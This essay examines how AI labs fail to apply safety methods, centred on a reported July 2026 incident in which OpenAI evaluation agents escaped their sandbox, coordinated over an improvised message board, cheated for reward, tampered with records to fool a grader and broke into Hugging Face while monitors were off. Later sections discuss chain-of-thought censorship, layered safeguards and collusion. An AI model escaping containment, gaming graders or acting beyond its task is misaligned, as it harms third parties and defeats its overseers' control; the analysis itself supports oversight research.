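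OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs, and Redwood Research worries that this could make problems in future models hard to fix. The effects may be hard to find later, because transcripts don't show reasoning that the model didn't write down. One reader of Redwood's review suggested that imitation could cause problems even if the old model's reasoning was honest, by teaching the new model that its reasoning should look presentable. The reader was unsure how much this mattered in practice, and neither lab has measured how much of this habit new models inherit from old ones.

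Models can also learn to censor their reasoning when graders see only their final answers. If training rewards a model for never mentioning something in its answers, it may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too. Redwood thinks that this and inheritance could each matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading, and that critics would be wrong to focus only on the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading isn't the main reason.

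This affects how much a lab could gain from better execution. A lab that never graded the chain of thought would avoid the kind of harm seen in Google's run, but it would still have to test whether the reasoning was informative. Whether a safeguard this fragile counts as a working method is a separate question. The accidents could also become more frequent as labs hand more of the training code to AI agents. A lab can at least record which models and training runs had exposed reasoning, and keep their transcripts out of the next model's training data. It can do this only for errors it has found, so the checks that take little effort are more valuable than they would seem from the damage to any one model.

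## Safeguards that were not running during the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

A model's written reasoning works as a safeguard only if a person or a program reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during a security evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models discussed what they were doing openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI had monitors that read such reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this evaluation. This problem is different from accidental grading, which can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. OpenAI's staff had also noticed signs of trouble three times, beginning about six weeks before the breach.

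### What staff saw and what they did

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report that OpenAI released the same day, August 26, give the following sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Nothing that OpenAI has described |
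| June 27 | Responders traced a security alert to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, which were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, blocked the route they had found and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new warning | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations |
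| July 11–13 | Nothing, while the agents breached Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | Responders began stopping the evaluation |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in the restart OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

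OpenAI never detected the attack on Hugging Face directly. While investigating the July 19 alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so, which Willison highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). By then, about a week had passed since the breach. If the agents had left OpenAI's own network alone, the alert would not have gone off, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server and might have traced the attack themselves.

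Responders began shutting down the evaluation about five and a half hours after the July 19 alert, and the agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems during that time. On July 29, staff found and shut down another model from the same family that was still in use.

### Why nobody connected the warnings

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The June 27 responders had identified it eight days earlier. So the information was lost within incident response, as well as between the responders and the team that had seen the problem in May. This resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA.

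Without the missing information, responders reasonably treated the July 5 incident as a security hole. They closed it and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. But the research model that later led the attack had been in training during the weeks when agents could message one another and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment. Repairing the service did not change what the model had learned, and on July 8, the day after the restart, the agents were again reaching the internet and exchanging messages. Someone who knew about all three warnings could have seen that the behavior had persisted for weeks and asked whether the model was safe to run at all.

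OpenAI's explanation is that this kind of behavior doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognizing it can take specialists from several teams. This is plausible, since a network engineer might see agents leaving notes for one another as just a curiosity, and an alignment researcher might never hear about the network alert.

The responders on June 27 picked out the alert, investigated it and correctly worked out what the agents were doing. Their error was judging that the evaluation could continue. Hindsight may still make the alert look more conspicuous than it was, as with the memo before Three Mile Island. Outsiders can't tell how much it stood out because OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June.

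OpenAI hasn't explained the June 27 advice, and neither its summary nor the technical report says what rule the staff were following. The summary says the early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have". The company says it is still reviewing how it handled the warnings.

The warnings became public slowly. OpenAI's first statement, on July 21, didn't mention the July 5 incident. Two employees described it at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and SC Media (2026) reported that a similar internal incident had occurred days before the breach. The late-May observation appeared in the August 26 documents, and Axios covered it in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

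### What the missing safeguards might have done

Before the breach, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many frontier models during training and of most of the coding agents its staff used. It considered these the highest-risk uses, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), because they can combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. By that standard, a test in a sealed environment would have looked safer, but OpenAI doesn't say this is why it didn't monitor the evaluation.

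After later tests, OpenAI concluded that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the evaluation with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. Another tool, which reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attempts OpenAI checked.

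These results are encouraging, but the company obtained them after the event, when it knew what to look for. During the investigation, it improved its monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the breach, so the version available in early July might have done worse. It would also help to know how often the improved monitor raises false alarms, because staff who get too many pages may stop taking them seriously.

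Even a perfect alert might not have prevented the breach. Staff received a genuine alert on June 27, understood what had caused it, and let the evaluation continue. Paging staff earlier, around July 9 or 10, would have helped only if whoever responded had not let the evaluation continue.

OpenAI describes some of these experiments as preliminary and says the tendency "can" drop 100-fold, which may not be the typical result. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so as a rough illustration, a 100-fold reduction would leave about seven. Because agents drew one another into the attack, it might never have begun with so few, but a small number of capable agents could still do damage.

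OpenAI had a good reason to leave some of these safeguards off. A filter that blocks hacking would make a test of hacking ability useless. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off for this reason. But a monitor that only read the model's reasoning and alerted staff could have run throughout without affecting the score, unless staff had to stop the test.

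A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would also have had plenty to find. One agent wrote that attacking a third party was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then decided that the goal still required a solution. The agents did try to tamper with records of their actions, but OpenAI found that they were trying to fool the automated grader and described these attempts explicitly in their reasoning.

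### Execution failure or misaligned models

There is a serious case that OpenAI had no sound alignment method to misapply. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI attributes the breach partly to four kinds of misaligned behavior: cheating to earn reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It says all current frontier models cheat for reward to some extent, and no lab has found a training method that reliably prevents it. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

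According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also had instructions to use one specific approach and a warning that they would fail if they used another. Many joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their task. They escaped the test environment, which OpenAI says it had checked, through software flaws that the company had not known about. OpenAI could not have fixed flaws it had not found, so it is hard to call that part of the breach a misapplied safeguard.

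The unknown flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why OpenAI took until July 19 to notice agents that had reached the internet on July 8. It was also unsafe to assume on July 7 that the rebuilt service had no more such flaws, because the agents had just found one. OpenAI repaired the service and kept using it, then removed it from these test environments after the breach.

Model misalignment doesn't excuse the lack of monitoring either, since monitoring is meant for models that may misbehave. The lapse fits the three conditions for an execution failure: a method existed that would probably have revealed the danger, OpenAI was already using it elsewhere, and the company lost its protection by not applying it here. The first condition is uncertain because the evidence that the method was sound comes from OpenAI's own tests after the event.

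The evaluation's design was another weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The evaluation's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have removed the 198 tasks, but then it might have missed a model becoming able to solve one. A better remedy is to let agents report that a task seems impossible without penalty, and OpenAI says it is now training models to make such reports.

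Another possibility is that leaving the evaluation unmonitored was a bad decision rather than an execution failure. OpenAI ranked its activities by risk and monitored those it considered most dangerous. If the people with the authority to accept the remaining risk understood it, they made a choice, even if it was a bad one. That defense is much weaker after July 5, because the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board. Whoever approved the restart on their advice probably didn't understand the risk they were accepting.

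The execution failure was therefore the missing monitoring and the mishandled warnings. These failures explain why OpenAI didn't stop the agents in time, but not why the agents tried to break out. With better execution, OpenAI might have prevented this breach but still had a model that would try again whenever its monitors were off.

### What outside investigators were allowed to examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behavior. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they interviewed nine of its researchers and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

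The outside investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the models, the agents' instructions and behavior, and the evaluation. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation, and its planned reforms. Almost all the material the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later, after the three warnings. Their investigation therefore can't confirm or refute OpenAI's account of who knew what, or its claim that monitoring would have caught the agents.

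Readers on the forum LessWrong criticized these limits when discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. One complained that the team was far too small, had far too narrow a scope, and couldn't run the model responsible for about 95% of the activity. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could remove non-public information and refuse the investigators access next time. This reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

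Others defended the exercise. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data after the team raised concerns about gaps, and the result was much better than the company's version alone. The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing to analyze the records. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. But they acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls while drafting and editing.

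The investigators had so many records to read that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack. The model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said in July that full investigations would require the ability to run the models involved, search their training data and interview staff. Investigators would also assess whether the developer's planned remedies addressed the causes. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. Its investigation with Redwood was of this narrower kind.

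Public authorities may be able to learn more. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that evaluations continued after both the June 27 and July 5 warnings, and says that important questions from an earlier letter remain unanswered. The objection slightly simplifies what happened after the July 5 warning, when OpenAI paused some evaluations and then restarted them on July 7. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena. Internal messages from June 27 could show what the on-call staff thought they were looking at, which neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators have explained.

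### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The requirement also covers every use of Astra that involves tools. Astra is a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing for release. The monitoring system checks the model's internal activity as the model produces each token, and passes anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. An increase that large will give managers a continuing reason to ask for exceptions.

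OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams together, so they no longer rely on one another to pass on warnings. If those teams can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June 27 responders would have had to stop the evaluation, because their alert was genuine.

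That assumes the system would have put the alert in the most serious class. OpenAI was still writing the rules for classifying alerts in August, and planned to require staff to report signs of unauthorized coordination between agents. The pause still depended on people. OpenAI was working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered a page, and on tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, which could shorten delays like the one on July 19.

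OpenAI also promised clearer rules about which teams must respond to an incident, who can stop a run, and who can approve restarting it. The rule about restarts is the most relevant to July 7. Naming someone to approve restarts would not by itself have made that person aware of the message board, so the rule also needs to specify what evidence they must see. For example, OpenAI could require a search of earlier alerts involving the same model before any restart.

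OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. But OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had separately found evidence that Astra's hacking ability might reach the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, which committed it to pausing development. The pause therefore doesn't show how much OpenAI would have slowed down because of the breach alone.

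## Whether a method that fails under ordinary error counts as working

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face breach should make its staff and software apply monitoring more reliably. A lab can also look for safety methods that keep working when people apply them badly. How much a lab needs such methods depends partly on what it means for an alignment technique to "work", and people disagree about that. On one view, a technique works if it succeeds when staff apply it as its designers specified, so management is to blame for any later failure. On the other, researchers haven't solved the problem until ordinary staff with ordinary deadlines can apply the technique reliably.

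Both views fit the invented case of the leaked test scenarios. The canary string would have kept the scenarios out of training if the conversion script had preserved it, so it seems fair to say the method was sound and the lab misused it. But files pass through many scripts at a lab, and a marker that disappears when someone changes a file's format is a fragile safeguard. The lab could instead have compared the text of every training task with that of its tests. This would miss some reworded scenarios and throw out some harmless material, but a missing header wouldn't affect it.

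### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers call these two standards efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is how well a treatment works in a careful trial, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary practice, where patients forget doses and doctors are in a hurry. The contraceptive pill has high efficacy but lower effectiveness, because people miss pills. Users of an intrauterine device have almost nothing to remember, so its efficacy and effectiveness are close.

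The gap between efficacy and effectiveness depends on how often people make mistakes and how much protection each mistake removes. A method's error tolerance is how much of its protection remains when people apply it imperfectly.

Suppose a lab can choose between two methods and would apply either one correctly 95% of the time. Method A keeps the model safe in 99.9% of correct uses but only 50% of faulty ones. Method B keeps it safe in 99% of correct uses and 95% of faulty ones. To get the overall failure rate, multiply the share of correct uses by their failure rate, do the same for faulty uses, and add the results:

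- Method A: 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.50 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%
- Method B: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.012, or 1.2%

In a laboratory where specialists make no mistakes, B fails ten times as often as A. In ordinary use, A fails more than twice as often as B. The comparison changes with the lab's error rate:

| Share of uses with a mistake | Method A fails | Method B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
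| 1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

Method A is better only if a lab makes mistakes in fewer than about 2% of uses. A lab that doesn't know its own error rate therefore can't tell which method to use, even if it knows each method's efficacy.

To measure error tolerance, we also need to know what would happen without any method. If an unprotected model would be safe half the time, a faulty use of A adds nothing. Using B correctly raises the chance of safety by 49 percentage points, and a faulty use still raises it by 45, so B keeps about 92% of its protection. A misapplied method can also be worse than none, as when chain-of-thought grading leaves a lab with a monitor that gives false reassurance.

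The example assumes that mistakes are equally common with both methods and happen at random. But a more complicated method probably leads to more mistakes, and a misaligned model might misbehave only when a safeguard was off. Method B is better than A, but it still wouldn't be good enough if a single failure could be catastrophic. If failures were independent, a lab that used B 100 times would have about a 70% chance of at least one failure, compared with 93% for A.

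### Yudkowsky's standards for a project

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI, starts from that possibility in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). He wrote the essay in 2017 to describe an organization that could be trusted to build AGI. Such an organization would need trustworthy leadership, secrecy about its research, strong security, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how alignment can fail, and enough resources to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

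His bar for "adequate" is high. Every member of the governing board must understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board must also accept that technical leaders may prepare to erase the system's disks in case the board suddenly tries to release the AI to everyone. The code must run on machines with no outside connection, in a guarded room. Staff must write down the assumptions behind their alignment method and keep checking that they are true.

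Yudkowsky set that standard because he expected very little room for error. He thought that for at least a year, anyone with the code could destroy the world by removing safeguards and running the system at full power. Even after that, he expected the first usable system to need constant supervision by people barely able to operate it safely. He was describing a technique that only an exceptional organization could use.

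He thought understanding alignment was the hardest requirement to meet. He knew of no "person-independent instructions" for getting better at inventing new safety measures, which the project's technical lead must be able to do. Ordinary staff can't yet learn this skill by following a procedure, so the project's safety would depend heavily on who was in charge.

Yudkowsky's writings support parts of both views of what "working" means. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines receiving a textbook from 100 years in the future, with all the simple ideas that "actually work robustly in practice". He thinks people could then probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in six months. On this account, people lack knowledge, specifically knowledge of methods that hold up in use.

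By contrast, *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI company would almost unavoidably fumble alignment even if today's technology made it possible. As evidence, it points out that Anthropic, which many people consider a leader on safety, has changed voluntary commitments at the last minute when it couldn't meet them. This is a reason to doubt a company's promises, but weaker evidence that it would botch a technical procedure. Whether failure is almost unavoidable also depends on how much error the procedure could tolerate, and nobody can know that about a method that doesn't exist yet.

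Rob Bensinger of MIRI took a position between these in the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay. He called learning to align an AI for a limited task the main obstacle. Someone would still have to apply the knowledge, and he thought humanity would then have "double-digit odds" of surviving and flourishing. That could mean 10% or 90%, so it's unclear how much he feared bad execution.

Raymond Arnold agreed with Yudkowsky's essay that no AI company had adequate infrastructure for safely deploying AGI. But he noted that Yudkowsky several times describes a standard and then warns that trying to reach it would make matters worse, and asked which approaches were practical. Another reader objected to the secrecy, because each additional person who understands a project can warn when it is about to do something stupid. Secrecy meant to prevent leaks could therefore leave more mistakes undiscovered.

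### Karnofsky's case for success despite poor practice

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, expects the problem to leave more room for error. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10 but still thought things would probably turn out well, which he calls "success without dignity". Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its cofounders, though his low rating does not favor the industry.

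His scenario starts with AIs of roughly human ability. Some may want things their developers didn't intend, as human employees do, but he doubts that most would be trying to take over the world or would be able to. Fairly simple precautions would then be enough to get useful work out of them. In a few months, huge numbers of these AIs might do millions of person-years of research on aligning stronger systems, measuring the risks and catching dangerous AIs. This could lead to better methods or effective regulation before superintelligence arrives.

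The argument depends on distinguishing AIs that are merely misaligned from those that also seek power. If a training mistake usually produces an AI that cuts corners, a lab can make many such mistakes and survive. Karnofsky thinks pessimists instead expect the chance of success to stay near zero until precautions pass some threshold, then rise sharply, so that doing half of what is needed achieves almost nothing. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tried hard to understand this view and failed. He suspects it assumes an AI that ruthlessly reshapes the world to fit a single goal.

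Karnofsky also compared AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, in which he thinks much of the policy response was useless or harmful but vaccines arrived quickly. The comparison shows that a good technology can make up for poor institutions, but not how often this happens. People also had time to correct their mistakes during the pandemic.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that people would have to get through many separate dangers, including misuse and human attempts to seize power. Karnofsky replied that cooperative AIs could help with those too. But he also described a problem for his own scenario, because an AI that did want power would do best to behave perfectly until people had put it in charge of almost everything. Poor safety practice would then appear harmless until it was too late to improve it.

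Some of Karnofsky's evidence is now out of date. In 2025 he found it encouraging that labs mostly trained models on short, well-defined tasks and that researchers had seen little power-seeking. A year later, OpenAI was training models for long tasks, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed the breach partly to cheating for reward, which fits his distinction between cheating and seeking power. But the agents attacked another company's systems, so an AI can do serious harm without seeking power.

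### Dividing the blame and choosing what to research

In the worked example, about 96% of method A's failures happen when someone misapplies it, compared with 21% of B's. An investigator examining A's failures one at a time would blame management almost every time. But switching to B would more than halve the failures without anyone becoming more careful. A long list of execution failures can therefore come from a careless lab, a method that requires too much care, or both.

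Comparing labs can help separate these causes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all graded the chain of thought by accident, which suggests that the mistake is easy to make and not specific to one company's managers. The labs are still at fault, because checks that take little effort would probably have found the larger errors.

How forgiving a method is also affects whether a lab gains more from preventing mistakes or from improving the method itself. Halving the lab's mistakes would cut the failure rate of A, the unforgiving method, from 2.6% to 1.3%, but would cut that of B, the forgiving one, only from 1.2% to 1.1%. Halving the failure rate in correct uses would barely change A's overall rate but would cut B's to 0.7%.

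Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a frontier lab can do a lot of good by developing safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to adopt. This would make safety work more effective across the industry, since even the best method doesn't help at a company that won't pay for it. But an ordinary mistake can still defeat a cheap method. For example, a monitor gives no protection if someone forgets to turn it on. The lab could fix this by setting up its software so that a model can't run without a working monitor. Forgetting the monitor would then delay an engineer's work instead of leaving the model unmonitored.

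More ambitious methods might tolerate more error. Bensinger, in his exchanges under Yudkowsky's essay, wanted developers to first build an AI that could safely do one narrow task, and only later one that acts on humanity's considered values. He accepted that the narrow version would probably be more brittle, because developers would have to choose exactly the right tasks and procedures. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested that an AI aimed at human values might tolerate some mistakes, since people want an AI that accepts correction, but he said nobody should rely on this without support from both theory and experiments.

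Wentworth also distinguished two ways of being 95% right. An AI whose picture of human values is slightly off everywhere might do reasonably well, but one that is badly wrong in 5% of situations could be disastrous. Bensinger objected to starting with the ambitious goal mainly because he didn't think developers could achieve it in the few months or years before someone else built an AI that destroyed the world. He added that a nearly correct attempt at it would carry a far larger risk of extreme suffering than a nearly correct attempt at the narrow goal. The worked example counts all failures as equal, so it leaves out such differences.

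### When nobody knows the correct procedure

The distinction between efficacy and effectiveness is useful only if people can tell correct use of a method from faulty use. Byrnes argues that nobody can yet write an adequate specification for AGI. If he is right, staff have no correct procedure to depart from, and a failure to align such a system would be first a failure of research. He sees the companies as an additional problem. He thinks that even if they had the science, they would lack the ability, culture and time for rigorous engineering, and mostly the desire as well.

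Managers may also be unable to recognize good work when the procedure is unknown. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said that staff at the US National Security Agency do well at jobs such as breaking into a particular router, because even a nontechnical manager can see whether they succeeded. But the reader thought someone who barely understood AI could convince the same managers that floundering was groundbreaking research.

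The distinction between method failure and execution failure also stops being useful if designers write instructions that nobody can follow. If method A's instructions said "never make a mistake", A would be 99.9% safe by definition, and management would be responsible for all the other failures. A method should therefore count as sound only if competent staff can follow its instructions and check that they have done so. This test is enough to decide whether an accident was an execution failure, but a lab about to use the method on a dangerous model also needs to know how well the method works when its own staff use it.

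Labs could measure this by deliberately making common mistakes in a safe setting, such as dropping a file's header or testing the wrong snapshot, and recording how much protection remains. But the results might not hold for stronger models. Byrnes compares this kind of problem to fearing that a nuclear bomb of a certain size could ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful wouldn't show whether the full-sized one was safe. Similarly, a gap in monitoring that is harmless with one model may do a great deal of harm with a model that can exploit it.

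## How one organizational fault can disable several safeguards

Defense in depth works well if a lab's safeguards fail at different times and for different reasons. If one fault weakens them all, a lab with five safeguards may be little safer than a lab with one.

The best-known picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason. His 1990 paper, *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, shows an organization as a row of planes, one behind another: senior decision makers, line managers, working conditions, front-line work and defenses. Every plane has weak points, and an accident needs a "trajectory of opportunity" through every plane. Later versions show the planes as slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

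Reason distinguished active failures, which have an immediate effect, from latent failures, which do no harm until something else sets them off. If an engineer leaves a monitor off in March, nobody may notice until a model misbehaves in June. Latent failures come mostly from designers, managers and maintenance staff, and senior people have the most opportunity to create them. Reason cited an analysis of 180 significant events reported at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators accounted for only about 8% of the 387 root causes, while most came from maintenance or from decisions by the organization and its managers.

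One latent failure can weaken several defenses at once. In Reason's example, a poor training department can leave staff overworked, rushed and unaware of hazards. At Chernobyl, the test plan required operators to switch off the emergency cooling system, and as the reactor became unstable, they improvised by disabling its remaining defenses. A risk estimate that treated these failures as independent would have been far too low.

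James Reason admitted that his terms were still vague, and that the idea of latent failures would be of little use if people could recognize them only after an accident. This is less of a problem for many faults at AI labs, because people can find them before an accident, for example by checking whether a monitor is running.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a lab has three safeguards and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million. This calculation understates the risk if one safeguard's failure makes the others more likely to fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme comparison. Ten safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together once in ten billion times if they were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always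 failed together.

Nuclear engineers use the beta-factor model for cases in between. It assumes that a share of each layer's failures, called β, comes from a common cause that disables every layer, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, then:

P(all fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

With three safeguards, *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause disables all three with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Independent failures add only 0.009³, or about 0.0000007. The total probability is about 0.001, a thousand times higher than if the safeguards failed independently.

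| Share of failures with a common cause | Two layers all fail | Three layers all fail | Four layers all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 1,000 |

When a tenth of failures are shared, a third safeguard adds almost no protection. Halving the shared failures would help much more, reducing the rate to about 1 in 2,000.

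Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from records of how often several broke down together. Labs have no such records, so the 10% here is only an illustration. A lab could start estimating β by testing its safeguards on examples of known bad behavior and recording how often they all miss the same one. The β model is also crude, because many causes disable only some layers and because a capable AI, unlike a pump, might wait until several were down.

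### Where a lab's safeguards share a cause

A deadline can shorten testing, code review and the setup of monitors at once. The OpenAI testers who complained in 2025 documented the pressure on testing, but it is conjecture that the same deadlines weakened other safeguards there. Reason describes a documented case of this pattern at sea, in which the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open while its crew was overworked, short-handed and under pressure from managers to keep to a tight schedule.

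A shared management chain is better documented at a lab. Before the Hugging Face breach, the June 27 alert and the July 5 outage could each serve as a warning only if OpenAI's incident responders recognized the danger. A third alarm sent to the same people might also have failed.

Shared software has also caused documented failures. Anthropic says accidental grading damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview's reasoning. Monitors during training, tests before release and monitors during internal use can all rely on that reasoning, so one coding error can weaken all three safeguards.

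Several safeguards can also depend on the same assumption, such as that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Claude Sonnet 5 appears to be able to tell the two apart, which makes that assumption doubtful, but it is still conjecture that any model has passed a whole set of safety tests by recognizing them. If one did, more tests of the same kind would raise managers' confidence without improving safety.

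Finally, a lab may use one family of models to write code, grade training and monitor behavior. Labs are known to train new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on faults. There is also some evidence of poor judgment when a model reviews others in its family, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. But Dung and Mai treat deliberate collusion between a model and its monitor as a hypothesis.

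### Whether alignment techniques fail together

Even a lab that applied every technique correctly could lose several at once if they stopped working under the same conditions. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. They examined seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people's preferences determine the reward in training.
- **AI feedback:** an AI judges the answers, following principles that people have written.
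- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may end up performing better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.
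- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, then uses the combined result to train a stronger one.

They asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. The technique may cost more than developers will pay. AI capabilities may become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to fake good behavior. AIs may collude with each other. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Judging work may be about as hard as doing it. A model may behave well in safety training but dangerously in new situations.

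| Technique | Cost | Growth in ability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | New situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
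| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | ? | ? | No | No | Yes |

"Yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. A question mark means Dung and Mai left the answer open or gave different answers in different places.

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization fit easily into the way labs already train models, so they take little extra work to adopt. They also share five of the seven weaknesses, so a lab that used all three would have three safeguards that could fail in many of the same ways. For example, all three need someone or something to judge the model's work, which becomes harder as the model surpasses its judge.

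Techniques that fail differently tend to have greater drawbacks or remain unproven. Scientist AI would have no goals to hide, but Dung and Mai expect such systems to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task. Debate and representation engineering complement each other well, since only bad behavior in new situations could defeat both. But as far as Dung and Mai knew in 2025, nobody had built debate into a leading general-purpose model.

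The two researchers call these theoretical judgments highly exploratory. A "yes" doesn't show how often a technique would fail, or whether two would fail at the same time, so nobody can calculate β from the table. The researchers cite one direct test, a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. Human feedback, training on examples of good answers, and adversarial training (practice on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior) together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

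The comparison also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, where labs have disclosed many of their errors. It has no column for mistakes in applying a technique, either. That column would have a "yes" in every row, since Dung and Mai acknowledge that every technique depends on people who write the code and on equipment that can malfunction.

### When an extra safeguard makes things worse

Perrow and Sagan went further and argued that adding safeguards can reduce safety. Leveson and colleagues accept much of this argument. Safety devices make a system more complex, and they have also directly caused accidents, many of which Perrow collected as examples. Backups also encourage people to take risks, as when Challenger's second set of O-rings reassured the managers who decided to launch.

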